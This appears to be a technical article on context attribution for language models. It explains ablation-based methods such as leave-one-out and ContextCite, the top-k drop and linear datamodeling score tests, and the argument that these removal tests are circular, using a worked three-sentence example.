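# Circularity between context attribution methods and the metrics that score them

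## What context attribution is and how removal tests score it

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. That text often includes a question, called the query, and material for answering it, called the context, such as a report the user pasted in or web pages a search tool fetched. The model generates an answer, called the response, using both the context and what it learned in training. Context attribution is the task of working out which parts of the context led the model to produce that response.

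Context attribution can show someone checking an answer against a long document which sentences to read. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) mentions other uses: crediting sources, finding context that a user could prune, and detecting some poisoning attacks, in which an attacker plants text in a web page to steer the answer. Researchers now mostly use the formulation from *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which introduced both an attribution method and two ways of testing any such method.

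### Sources and scores

Suppose a user asks in what year a town's museum opened, and supplies three sentences.

- A: "The museum opened its doors in 1987."
- B: "Visitors have been coming to the museum since it opened in 1987."
- C: "The museum is one of several that the town opened in the 1980s."

The model responds, "The museum opened in 1987." A and B both contain this fact. C narrows the answer to a decade, which helps a little.

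Each of the three sentences is a source, meaning a unit of the context that receives a score. Researchers choose the size of a source, which can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences, which gives them about 32 sources for the average news article in one of their datasets and about 166 for the average Wikipedia article in another, with a maximum of 872. Liaw and colleagues use single tokens, though their technique also works for larger groups.

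A context attribution method takes the list of sources and returns a number for each, called its attribution score. The ContextCite paper denotes the method by τ (tau) and formally requires only that each score signify the "importance" of its source to the response, which leaves open what "importance" means, and nearly all the difficulty of the subject lies in defining it.

A method can attribute a single sentence of a response by using the probability of that sentence given the context, the query and the response up to that point. This can miss indirect sources, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate with the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the birth year that the model has just written, so a method may find no source for the second sentence even though the birth year came from the context. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using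 Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats this as a gap to close, and holds that attribution to the prompt should include influence that reaches the output through intermediate generated tokens.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution, and the field has kept its names for them. Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support a statement, for instance because the statement appears in them word for word, paraphrases them or follows logically from them. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce the statement. Contribution therefore depends on the particular model and run, whereas the same sources would corroborate a sentence whichever model wrote it.

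Corroborative and contributive methods should give different results when a model misreads a passage. Suppose the museum's context also contains the sentence "The architect who built the town library in 1979 later drew the plans for the museum", and the model responds that the architect drew up the museum plans in 1979. Nothing in the context supports this claim, so a corroborative method should return nothing. A contributive method should return the sentence about the library, since the model got the date from it. The contributive result is the useful one for finding out how the error arose, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this kind of case as their reason for studying contribution.

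The opposite mismatch is probably more common in practice. Models have a good deal of in-weight knowledge, which is information learned in training and available without any context. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of Germany. A model that learned the answer in training may write "Berlin" and then cite a retrieved document that contains the same answer. The citation is correct, but the document did not contribute to the answer. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were of this after-the-fact kind. A contributive method should give such a document a score near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that users may find this unintuitive, because the document plainly states the answer.

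The faithfulness of a set of scores is how well they reflect what the model relied on, and their plausibility is how well they match what people judge to be the relevant evidence. A method that put the Berlin document at the top would give plausible but unfaithful scores. Wallat and colleagues use a narrower definition of faithfulness, counting a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The library sentence would fail their definition, even though it is a good contributive attribution. The wider sense, which does not require support, is the one that fits contributive scores.

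### Taking a source away

Worledge and colleagues first defined contribution for training data, by comparing a model with a copy trained without the source. An appendix to their paper describes a similar comparison for a source in the context, between the output and what it would have been without that source. This takes much less compute than training another model. Later work uses this comparison as its working definition of importance. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, write that a set of tokens influences a model when removing those tokens would substantially affect what it generates. Liaw and colleagues likewise describe the whole task as estimating how removing parts of a prompt changes the output.

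An ablation is the removal of one or more sources. The experimenter keeps the response unchanged and measures the probability the model now assigns to it. The method used to remove a source is called the removal operation. ContextCite deletes the text, though its inventors note that a placeholder could replace it instead. Liaw and colleagues suppress the model's attention to a token, partially if needed, and note that researchers have not settled on one way of doing this.

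Methods of attribution fall into three broad families:

- Ablation-based methods compute their scores from the measured effects of ablations.
- Attention methods add up the weights with which the model's attention mechanism draws on each source while it generates the response.
- Gradient methods use calculus to estimate how sensitive the response's probability is to small changes in the numerical representation of each source.

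The simplest ablation-based method is leave-one-out. It removes one source, records the fall in the response's log-probability, and puts the source back before removing the next. (Liaw and colleagues record the log-probability after removal without the subtraction, which doesn't change the order of the sources.) The method needs one run of the model per source, so 872 sentences need 872 runs, and much of the literature is about getting similar scores with less computation. ContextCite measures a limited number of random ablations, 32 in its smallest version, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results, using its weights as scores. Liaw and colleagues prove that, if the model's output varies smoothly enough as tokens fade out, the number of runs can depend on the acceptable error and not on the length of the context. Their paper treats the leave-one-out value as the quantity to estimate,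 so an accurate method is by definition one that comes close to it.

### An example with three sources

Keeping or removing each of the museum context's three sources gives eight versions, from the full text to an empty context. The table lists a log-probability for the response "The museum opened in 1987" under each version. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Sources kept | Sources removed | Log-probability of the response | Fall from the full context |
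|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | none | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| A, C | B | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C | A | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| A, B | C | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| A | B, C | −2.2 | 1.2 |
| B | A, C | −2.3 | 1.3 |
| C | A, B | −6.0 | 5.0 |
| none | A, B, C | −7.0 | 6.0 |

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is usually tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean the response is more probable. With natural logarithms, −1.0 corresponds to a probability of about 37% and −7.0 to about 0.1%. A fall of 1.0 in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 5.0 divides it by about 150.

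Every row below the top one is an ablation. Deleting A lowers the response's score by only 0.2 because B still states the year, and deleting B lowers it by 0.1 because A still states it. Deleting both lowers it by 5.0. The bottom row shows that this imaginary model has almost no in-weight knowledge of the museum, since it assigns the response a very low probability without any context.

### The top-k drop

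Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose two measures of how good a set of scores is, and both work by ablation. Tests of this kind are removal tests. The top-k drop rests on the thought that, if a method has found the sources that matter most, removing them should hurt the response most:

Top-k-drop(τ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | Ablate(C, v(τ, k)), Q)

Here p is the probability that the language model assigns, R is the response, C is the context, Q is the query, and the vertical bar means "given". The symbol τ is the method under test, and k is a whole number that the experimenter picks. An ablation vector v has one entry per source, 1 if the source stays and 0 if it is removed. The vector v(τ, k) has zeros for the k sources that τ scored highest, and Ablate(C, v) is the context without the sources marked zero. The formula is therefore the log-probability of the response given the full context,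 minus its log-probability after those k sources are removed. A larger difference is a better score for the method.

The drop can be read off the table from a method's ranking alone. If one method scores A, B and C at 5, 4 and 2, and another scores them at 4, 2 and 5, the first ranks A highest and the second ranks C highest. For k = 1, removing A gives the first method a drop of 0.2, while removing C gives the second a drop of 1.0. For k = 2, removing A and B leaves only C and gives the first method a drop of 5.0, while removing C and A gives the second 1.3. For k = 3, all three are removed and both methods get 6.0. The real experiments use k = 1, 3 and 5, with the drop computed separately for each sentence of a response and averaged over up to 1,000 examples from each dataset.

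The formula holds R fixed, so the model does not write a new answer after the ablation, and the test measures only how likely the old wording has become. Worledge and colleagues had already distinguished comparing wording from comparing meaning, using a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source led the model to write "3,475,000 meters", the wording would change but the content would not, and a test that compared meanings would not count the source as contributing. The top-k drop cannot distinguish a change in wording from a change in content. In the museum example, the model without C might be more likely to write "It opened its doors in 1987", in which case some of C's drop of 1.0 would come from phrasing. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, make the related objection that both of ContextCite's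 measures depend on likelihood and do not directly check whether the model still gets the task right.

### The linear datamodeling score

The top-k drop uses only the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses every score, including how far apart the scores are. Researchers on training data devised it, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues carried it over to contexts:

LDS(τ) = ρ( {f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)}, {g(v₁), …, g(vₘ)} )

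The vectors v₁ to vₘ are m ablation vectors chosen at random. For each vector, f(v) = p(R | Ablate(C, v), Q) is the measured probability of the original response when only the sources marked 1 remain. g(v) is the sum of the scores that τ gave to those remaining sources; the ContextCite paper writes it as f̂_τ and treats it as the method's prediction of the ablation's effect. ρ (rho) is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient. It equals 1 when the predictions and measurements rank the ablations in the same order, is around 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and equals −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Because only order matters, it makes no difference that f is a probability and the table lists logarithms.

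With three sources, one can use all eight versions of the context instead of a random sample. Sampling is needed with 32 sources because there would be more than four billion versions. Under the A-first scores of 5, 4 and 2, the full context sums to 11, A and B to 9, A and C to 7, B and C to 6, A alone to 5, B alone to 4, C alone to 2, and the empty context to 0. Compared with the table, this order has one real mistake. It puts the pair A and B second, but that pair belongs fourth, behind the two pairs that include C. The correlation is 0.93.

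The C-first scores also have an LDS of 0.93. They get all the pairs right but wrongly predict that C alone would do better than A alone or B alone. So the LDS cannot distinguish two methods that the top-1 drop and the top-2 drop rank in opposite orders. Different invented scores would have given different correlations, but the underlying problem would remain because A and B are substitutes, and a sum of fixed scores cannot express that the value of one depends on whether the other is present.

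### The problem of a shared procedure

Both measures delete some sources, keep the response fixed, and measure how its probability changes. Leave-one-out computes its scores this way, and ContextCite gets its scores from a surrogate model fitted to the results of many such deletions. Attention and gradient methods usually don't delete anything. When a removal test compares all these methods, only some of them have already used a version of the test to produce their scores.

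Trinh and colleagues compared four attribution methods and observed that the top-1 drop is closely aligned with leave-one-out by construction, since both measure how removing a single source changes the likelihood. They also observed that the LDS is closely aligned with the objective that ContextCite fits. They conclude that such evaluations tend to favour methods whose scoring matches the assumptions of the test. If they are right, a method may score well in a removal test either because it found the sources that the model relied on or because it computes its scores by the same procedure that the test uses to grade them.

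## How ablation methods and removal tests compute the same quantities

A two-line proof shows that leave-one-out and the top-1 drop are the same measurement. ContextCite and the LDS have the same target but use different formulas. Other methods, which approximate leave-one-out or use the effects of ablations to train a model, are less closely related to the removal tests.

### Leave-one-out and the top-1 drop

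Leave-one-out gives the i-th source, sᵢ, the score

LOO(i) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

When k = 1, the top-k drop measures the effect of removing only the source a method ranks first, so it equals that source's leave-one-out score. Leave-one-out ranks the source with the largest such score first, so no other method can get a larger drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make the same point by calling leave-one-out an "oracle" for the k = 1 case.

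A high top-1 drop is thus not evidence in favour of leave-one-out, because leave-one-out would score highest with any language model and any text. The metric is still informative about the other methods, because it measures how close each comes to picking the source that leave-one-out would pick.

The identity holds only if the method and the test use the same model, response, division into sources and removal operation. Liaw and colleagues mask attention to a token and leave the remaining tokens at their original positions, whereas deleting text shifts all later tokens to earlier positions. Leave-one-out scores computed by masking could therefore put a different source first than a test that deletes text, though the two will probably agree in most cases.

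The guarantee also holds only at k = 1. Finding the pair of sources whose joint removal has the largest effect would require trying every pair, which means 13,695 runs for a Wikipedia article of 166 sentences, and close to a billion for sets of five. Leave-one-out instead selects the sources with the largest individual effects, which need not have the largest joint effect, so it may or may not score highest at k = 3 and k = 5.

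### ContextCite and the linear datamodeling score

ContextCite measures many sources at once and then works out how much each contributed. The procedure has six steps.

1. Split the context into d sources, and fix the response R or the single statement to attribute.
2. Draw an ablation vector v at random from all 2ᵈ possible ones. This amounts to tossing a coin for each source to decide whether it stays.
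3. Delete the text of the removed sources, run the model, and record the probability p that it assigns to R.
4. Convert p to its logit, y = log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are n pairs of v and y. The experiments use n = 32, 64, 128 and 256.
6. Fit the linear surrogate model y ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, and return the weights w₁ to w_d as the scores.

The logit is there because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a linear function can take any value. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. A constraint of this kind is necessary because there are often more sources than ablations. One of the paper's examples has 98 sentences and 32 ablations, so without a penalty infinitely many sets of weights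 could fit the data perfectly.

Setting most weights to zero makes sense only if most sources don't matter. If so, by a known result about sparse regression, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number. To support the premise that most sources don't matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues count the relevant sources in two datasets and find that there are often few. They count a source as relevant if removing it alone changes the probability of the statement by a factor of two or more, which is itself a leave-one-out measurement. In the museum example, only sentence C would count as relevant, even though A and B are the sentences that give the year. The contexts in the two datasets may therefore have somewhat more relevant sources than the count suggests.

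The LDS adds up ContextCite's scores for the sources that remain after an ablation, which gives the surrogate model's prediction without the constant b. Leaving out the constant doesn't change the order of the predictions. Converting probabilities to logits doesn't change their order either, because a higher probability always has a higher logit. For ContextCite, the LDS is therefore the rank correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the quantity it was fitted to predict, measured on a new batch of random ablations. This is an ordinary validation check on a regression, and the ContextCite paper recommends using it as one. A user who doubts the scores can hold back a few ablations and compute the LDS on them.

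Leave-one-out is a linear fit too. If a linear model is fitted to only the full context and the d versions with one source missing, there are d + 1 measurements and d + 1 unknowns, so the model passes through every measurement and its weights are the leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out and ContextCite differ in which ablations they fit. Leave-one-out uses contexts missing at most one source, and the top-1 drop also removes just one source. ContextCite uses random ablations with about half the sources missing, and the LDS also tests on random ablations.

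Some methods make intermediate choices about how to weight ablations. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two older methods for explaining classifiers, both fit linear models to ablations of a classifier's input. LIME gives more weight to ablations that stay close to the original input. Kernel SHAP chooses weights that make the fitted coefficients Shapley values. A source's Shapley value is its average contribution across all possible orders of adding the sources. ContextCite weights all its ablations equally. Each choice produces different scores, and someone could design a removal test to match any of them.

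### Both methods on the museum example

The museum table from the previous section gives a measured value for each of the eight versions of the context, so we can compute both sets of scores by hand. The leave-one-out scores are the falls listed there for removing one sentence: 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 1.0 for C.

For the linear fit, take ordinary least squares on the log-probabilities of all eight versions. This is ContextCite without the sampling, the logit or the LASSO penalty. The weight of a sentence is then the average over the four versions that include it, minus the average over the four that don't. For A these averages are −1.575 and −4.125, so its weight is 2.55. The same calculation gives 2.45 for B and 1.05 for C. (Using logits gives 2.71, 2.59 and 1.26, and Shapley values on the log-probabilities come to 2.53, 2.43 and 1.03. The order is the same each time.)

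| | Leave-one-out | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0.2 | 2.55 |
| Score of B | 0.1 | 2.45 |
| Score of C | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| Top-1 drop | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Top-2 drop | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| LDS | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Leave-one-out scores A only with B present. The linear fit averages over versions of the context, and A matters a great deal in the half that lack B. C's score barely depends on the method, because no other sentence provides the same information.

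Each method does better on the test closest to its own construction. Leave-one-out necessarily has the larger top-1 drop. It has the lower LDS mainly because it gives C a score of 1.0 and A and B a combined score of 0.3, which predicts that the response is more probable with C alone than with A and B. The response is actually less probable with C alone, with a measured log-probability of −6.0, compared with −2.0 for A and B.

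Both columns come from the same eight numbers, so the two methods differ only in how they summarise the model's behaviour, and each test favours one kind of summary. No ranking could get the best result at both k = 1 and k = 2 here. To do best at k = 1, a ranking has to start with C, the most damaging single removal, but then its top two can't be A and B, the most damaging pair.

The linear fit is also less closely tied to the LDS than leave-one-out is to the top-1 drop, which it equals. Least squares minimises the size of the errors, while the LDS depends only on the order of the predictions. Scores of 5, 3 and 4 for A, B and C would reach an LDS of 0.95, slightly above the linear fit's. Equal scores for all three would also reach 0.95, because keeping more sentences generally raises the probability. With so few sources, the gap between 0.86 and 0.93 doesn't mean much.

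### Approximating leave-one-out

Several methods have leave-one-out as their explicit target and compete on cost. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine four shortcuts:

- The model can reuse its stored computation for all the text that comes before the removed source, since that text has not changed. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster.
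- Removing whole paragraphs first shows which ones matter, and only the sentences in those paragraphs then need individual scores.
- A smaller model from the same family can stand in for the large one. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents, the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model. For a 1-billion-parameter model the correlation was 0.88.
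- The small model can also do a first pass, after which the large model rescores only the most promising sources.

Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. To measure how much accuracy they lose, Liu and colleagues compute exact leave-one-out scores on the large model and use a statistical outlier test to find the few sources with unusually high scores. They then use average precision, a measure from information retrieval, to check how near the top each method ranks those sources. It equals 1 when all of them come first.

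Using leave-one-out scores as the reference answers is a sensible way to test an approximation of them, but a poor way to find out which sources matter. ContextCite, one of the baselines in the comparison, loses points whenever it departs from leave-one-out, even where the departure is reasonable. If C counted as the one outlier in the museum example, the linear fit would rank C last of three and get an average precision of one third.

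Liaw and colleagues have the same target but give a mathematical guarantee. They assign each token a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully masked), so the log-probability of the response becomes a smooth function of these weights. A Taylor expansion describes this function near the full context by its slope, curvature and higher-order terms. A single backward pass, a calculation also used in training, gives the slope with respect to every token. There are too many higher-order terms to compute individually, since n tokens have nʳ coefficients of order r, so the algorithm measures these terms along random directions and averages the results after discarding extreme values. It also identifies the tokens likely to have the noisiest estimates and computes their leave-one-out values exactly.

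The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which says that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough:

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

Here T⁽ʳ⁾ is the collection of all coefficients of order r, the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and α(B) is a bound that may depend on B. If the condition holds and α(4) doesn't grow with the context, a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε is enough to estimate every leave-one-out value with an error proportional to ε. The paper also proves that no algorithm restricted to the same kind of query can do better by more than a constant factor.

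A bound on the error in leave-one-out estimates also limits how far a method's top-1 drop can fall below the maximum. If every estimate is within e of the true value, the source with the highest estimate has a true value within 2e of the highest true value. We therefore know before running the test that the method's top-1 drop will be at most 2e below the maximum, provided the test masks sources in the same way as the leave-one-out calculation.

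It is still mostly unknown whether real contexts satisfy the condition. The experiment uses a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one question, and twelve short passages, of which only the seventh contains the answer. Liaw and colleagues computed the value for that passage exactly and sketched the other eleven, and the terms did shrink over the four orders they measured. They present the experiment as a minimal proof of concept.

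### Ablation effects as a training reward

A model can also learn from ablations to write its own citations. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, start with a model that writes a statement and then lists the context sentences that it cites for it. If r is the statement and E is the set of cited sentences, the reward for the citation is

[log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)] + [log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)]

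The query and the earlier part of the response stay in place throughout. The first bracket is the top-k drop for a method whose top k sources are those in E. The second bracket compares the response's log-probability given only the cited sentences with its log-probability given the full context. A citation scores well on both if removing the cited sentences makes the response less likely and removing the rest does not. Since log p(r | C) cancels, the total is log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

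In the museum example, citing A and B scores 5.0 for the first bracket and −1.0 for the second, a total of 4.0. Citing A alone scores −1.0, because B can replace it, and citing C alone scores −4.0. Unlike leave-one-out, this reward credits the two sentences that contain the year. But citing all three sentences scores 6.0, the highest total, so a model that simply maximised the reward would cite the whole context.

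Chuang and colleagues guard against this with limits on length. In one version of their method, the model samples ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward, after excluding candidates longer than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence. In the other, they train the model to prefer the improved citations over its original ones. They pad the originals with random nearby sentences because the improved citations tend to be longer. Without this padding, the trained model's citations averaged 153 tokens instead of 106, and their precision on HotpotQA fell from 82.3 to 62.9.

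Scoring the trained model by top-k drop would measure half of its training reward. Chuang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o judge whether the cited sentences support each statement. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 79.1 when they used both versions together. This gain can't come from a shared formula, but it is evidence about support, while the reward was meant to capture what caused the statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* also learns from measured ablations, but its method is based on attention weights.

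### What a shared target leaves open

Of these methods, only exact leave-one-out at k = 1 is certain to do well in the test it resembles. ContextCite has to predict the effects of ablations it has not seen, and even 256 ablations cover almost none of the possible versions of a 32-sentence article. A surrogate can fit its own ablations perfectly and still predict new ones badly, which usually happens when it fits many weights to few measurements. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this with held-out ablations on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles, and found that LASSO needed fewer ablations than ordinary least squares to predict well. The museum calculation avoided this risk because the fit and the LDS used the same eight versions.

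A linear surrogate can also fail because the model's behaviour isn't linear. In the museum example, the fit is off by 1.1 to 1.2 on each of the eight versions. It predicts a log-probability of about 0.2 for the full context, which would be a probability of 119%. The cause is the overlap between A and B, a kind of interaction, meaning that the effect of one source depends on which others are present. More ablations wouldn't help, since the fit already uses all eight versions.

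Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesize that linearity fails when many sources contain the same information, but they don't test this. They report lower LDS values when the sources are single words instead of sentences, and suggest that stronger dependencies between words may be one reason. Other evidence suggests that interactions are often mild. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example with 98 sentences, two sources account for most of the response, and removing both has about the same effect as the sum of removing each separately. On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out scores. However, a correlation over all paragraphs could be this high even if a small share of them contained substitutes like A and B.

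A small number of ablations can miss sources altogether. If five sentences state the same fact, a random ablation removes all five with a probability of 1 in 32, so there is a 36% chance that 32 ablations never do so. With ten such sentences, the chance is 97%. When no ablation removes every copy, the model has the fact in every run, and the data contain almost no sign that it relies on those sentences.

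Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use the results of earlier ablations to choose each new one, so as to make better use of a small budget. Their method also fits a linear model, but it keeps a probability distribution over the weights. Before each run, it draws one set of weights from this distribution and includes only the sources whose drawn weight is positive. It then updates the distribution with the measured log-probability. With 40 runs per response, the method gave larger drops than ContextCite on all three datasets. Pan and colleagues think this is probably because LASSO needs more samples to identify the right sources when there are many. They acknowledge that ContextCite's broader sampling may give better attributions when the budget is large.

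## Whether scoring by removal is a circular argument

The objection that removal tests are circular is older than context attribution. Ju, Zhang and colleagues raised it about text classifiers in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021). The usual defence is that influence means the effect of removal, so a removal test measures the right thing by definition. That defence works, but only for a narrower claim than researchers usually want to make.

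### The charge

Ju and colleagues examine a metric called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. The experimenter modifies the k% of words that a method scored highest and averages the fall in the probability of the predicted category over many inputs. If the modification is deletion and the k% shrinks to one word, the result is a leave-one-out score, as with the top-1 drop. The argument they build on this has six steps:

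1. An attribution method is faithful if its scores reflect the model's actual reasoning process.
2. Nobody can observe that process directly, so a test needs something to stand in for it.
3. Removal tests use the change in the model's output after a modification.
4. That change is itself an attribution score, for one word or for a group of words.
5. Nobody has shown that this attribution score is faithful.
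6. A good result therefore shows agreement with another attribution method, and does not show faithfulness.

Step 4 is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on step 5. Ju and colleagues support step 5 by pointing out that we can't simply declare one way of modifying the input to be the faithful one.

An argument is circular only if it assumes its own conclusion. The argument that leave-one-out is faithful because it gets the largest top-1 drop is circular, since it works only if single removals already reveal what the model relied on. An attention method computes its scores from attention weights rather than removals, so testing it by top-1 drop is not circular. The objection in that case is that nobody has validated the reference the experimenter compares it with.

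To show that this matters in practice, Ju and colleagues scored three methods on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces the word with alternatives to which BERT assigns high probability and averages over them. HEDGE scores a span by replacing the rest of the sentence with a padding token. The table gives the AOPC results under three kinds of modification. Higher values are better.

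| Modification in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the important words | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pad the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method comes first in the test that most resembles it, and a second metric gave the same three winners. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests for quantitative comparisons at all. The experiment seems to support the weaker conclusion that a ranking means little unless it is reported with the modification that produced it. HEDGE came last under both deletion and replacement, so part of the ranking stayed the same across those two tests. The padding test differs from the other two in both which words it modifies and how it modifies them.

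### The reply from the definition of influence

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the effect of removal is influence itself, not a proxy for it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang et al.) defines influence this way and calls measured ablations its ground truth. On this view the measured effect is a fact about the model, and asking whether it is faithful makes no more sense than asking whether a correct count of the sources is faithful. Leave-one-out's guaranteed success at k = 1 is then harmless, because the method and the metric make the same measurement and should agree.

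Cohen-Wang and colleagues took the definition from earlier work on input features, training data and model components, so it was not invented to favour one method. In the ContextCite paper, they also argue that contributive scores are in principle easy to evaluate, because removing a source that led to the response should substantially change the response. They present this as an advantage over the citations that a model writes for itself, which are hard to validate.

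A method can also fail the test. In the ContextCite experiments, averaging a model's attention weights came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, a result that the definition did not determine in advance. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduces AT2, which uses ablations on training examples to learn how much weight to give each part of the attention mechanism, then scores new contexts without ablating them. If AT2 does well on a new context, it has predicted the results of ablations it did not run. This is an ordinary empirical success, which "similarity between two attribution methods" describes poorly.

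### Where the reply stops

Two claims are easy to run together here:

- The scores predict how deleting sentences changes the probability of this response.
- The scores show which sentences the model relied on.

The reply fully answers the charge of circularity against the first claim. The second claim also assumes that the effect of removing a source tracks how much the model relied on it. The ContextCite paper moves quickly from the first claim to the second. After reporting top-k drops and LDS values, it concludes that the method identifies the sources that "cause" the model to generate a statement.

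That further premise has two halves. The first, which the ContextCite paper states, is that if a source led to the response, removing it should affect the response. The second is the converse, that if removing a source affects the response, the source led to it. Interpreting a large drop as evidence of reliance requires the second half. The first half can fail when sources overlap. If the model in the museum example copied the year from sentence A, it relied on A, but removing A causes little drop because B repeats the year. The second half can fail when the removal operation itself causes the drop, for example if deletion leaves the model with a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

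Defining influence as the effect of removal works for sets of sources: A and B are jointly influential, since removing both has an effect of 5.0. But an attribution method has to return one score per source, and the definition includes no rule for dividing the 5.0 between A and B. A context with d sources has 2ᵈ − 1 possible removals and only d scores, so the definition alone doesn't determine the scores.

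The two sides define faithfulness differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) contrasts two possible conceptions: an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation uses the features it names, or if removing those features lowers the model's score. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of how researchers define such properties, describes faithfulness as capturing the model's true decision-making process, which is closer to the first conception. Ju and colleagues also start from the first, while the definitional reply starts from the second. A researcher can therefore avoid their objection by claiming less, but the reply doesn't refute it.

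Generalising from one response to the model's overall behaviour requires a further assumption. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation supports no conclusion about a model's decision function unless we assume that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. It discusses explanations of individual decisions in general, but the point seems to apply to removal scores too. Even if the scores for the museum question are accurate, we can't infer from them which sentence the model would use if the same three came in a different order.

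### Every distribution of removals has its own best scores

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, worked out which scores a removal test rewards. Their metric, called infidelity, is

INFD(Φ) = E[ (I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here f is the model's output as a function of the input x, and Φ is the list of scores. The perturbation I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over the distribution the experimenter draws I from. For contexts, x is a list with a 1 for each source, and I has a 1 for each source removed. Then I · Φ is the sum of the removed sources' scores, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the measured fall in log-probability. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting this fall from the scores, so lower is better.

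Yeh and colleagues prove a result that, in slightly simpler notation, reads as follows. If the matrix E[I Iᵀ] is invertible, the scores with the lowest possible infidelity are

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[ I (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]

This is the usual formula for a least-squares fit without a constant term, and the best scores are unique under the stated condition. The right-hand side depends on the distribution of I, so the best scores depend on which removals the test uses. If the test removes one source at a time, Φ* gives the leave-one-out scores. If it samples sets of sources with the Kernel SHAP weights, Φ* gives the Shapley values. With continuous inputs, if the test changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, Φ* gives the gradient.

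If the test always makes the same change, such as removing the whole context, the matrix isn't invertible and many sets of scores tie for best. Any set of scores that adds up to the total fall then has an infidelity of zero. In the museum example, a method could achieve this by giving all 6.0 to sentence C. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, always gets zero on this test because its scores always add up to the total change.

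We can calculate infidelity for the museum example under two distributions, one that removes a single sentence and one that picks any of the eight versions with equal probability. The best scores for A, B and C under single removals are the leave-one-out scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 1.0. Under random removals they are 1.96, 1.86 and 0.46. (They differ from the linear fit in the previous section because infidelity has no constant term.)

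| | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, random removals |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Best scores for random removals | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Neither row is a better account of the model in general. The result fixed the order within each column before we put in any numbers, so the measurements determined only the size of the gaps. When two methods have different targets, a metric built on one of those targets measures only how far the other method is from that target, not which method is better overall.

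The proof covers squared error. The LDS and the top-k drop may have optima other than Φ*. Yeh and colleagues also warn that infidelity may not capture everything we want from an explanation.

The reason for preferring one distribution has to come from outside the metric. Yeh and colleagues, for example, remove whole squares from a photograph instead of scattered pixels. Removing scattered pixels destroys very little information, because the neighbouring pixels show much the same thing. The equivalent for the museum context would be to remove A and B together, because they state the same fact.

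If the sources' effects are additive, every distribution with an invertible matrix gives the same Φ*, so the choice of test doesn't affect which scores are best. Many contexts are close to this case if interactions between sources are usually mild, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest. The choice of test matters most when several sources repeat the same fact, which is probably common when a search tool returns several pages on one subject.

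### Explanations as local approximations

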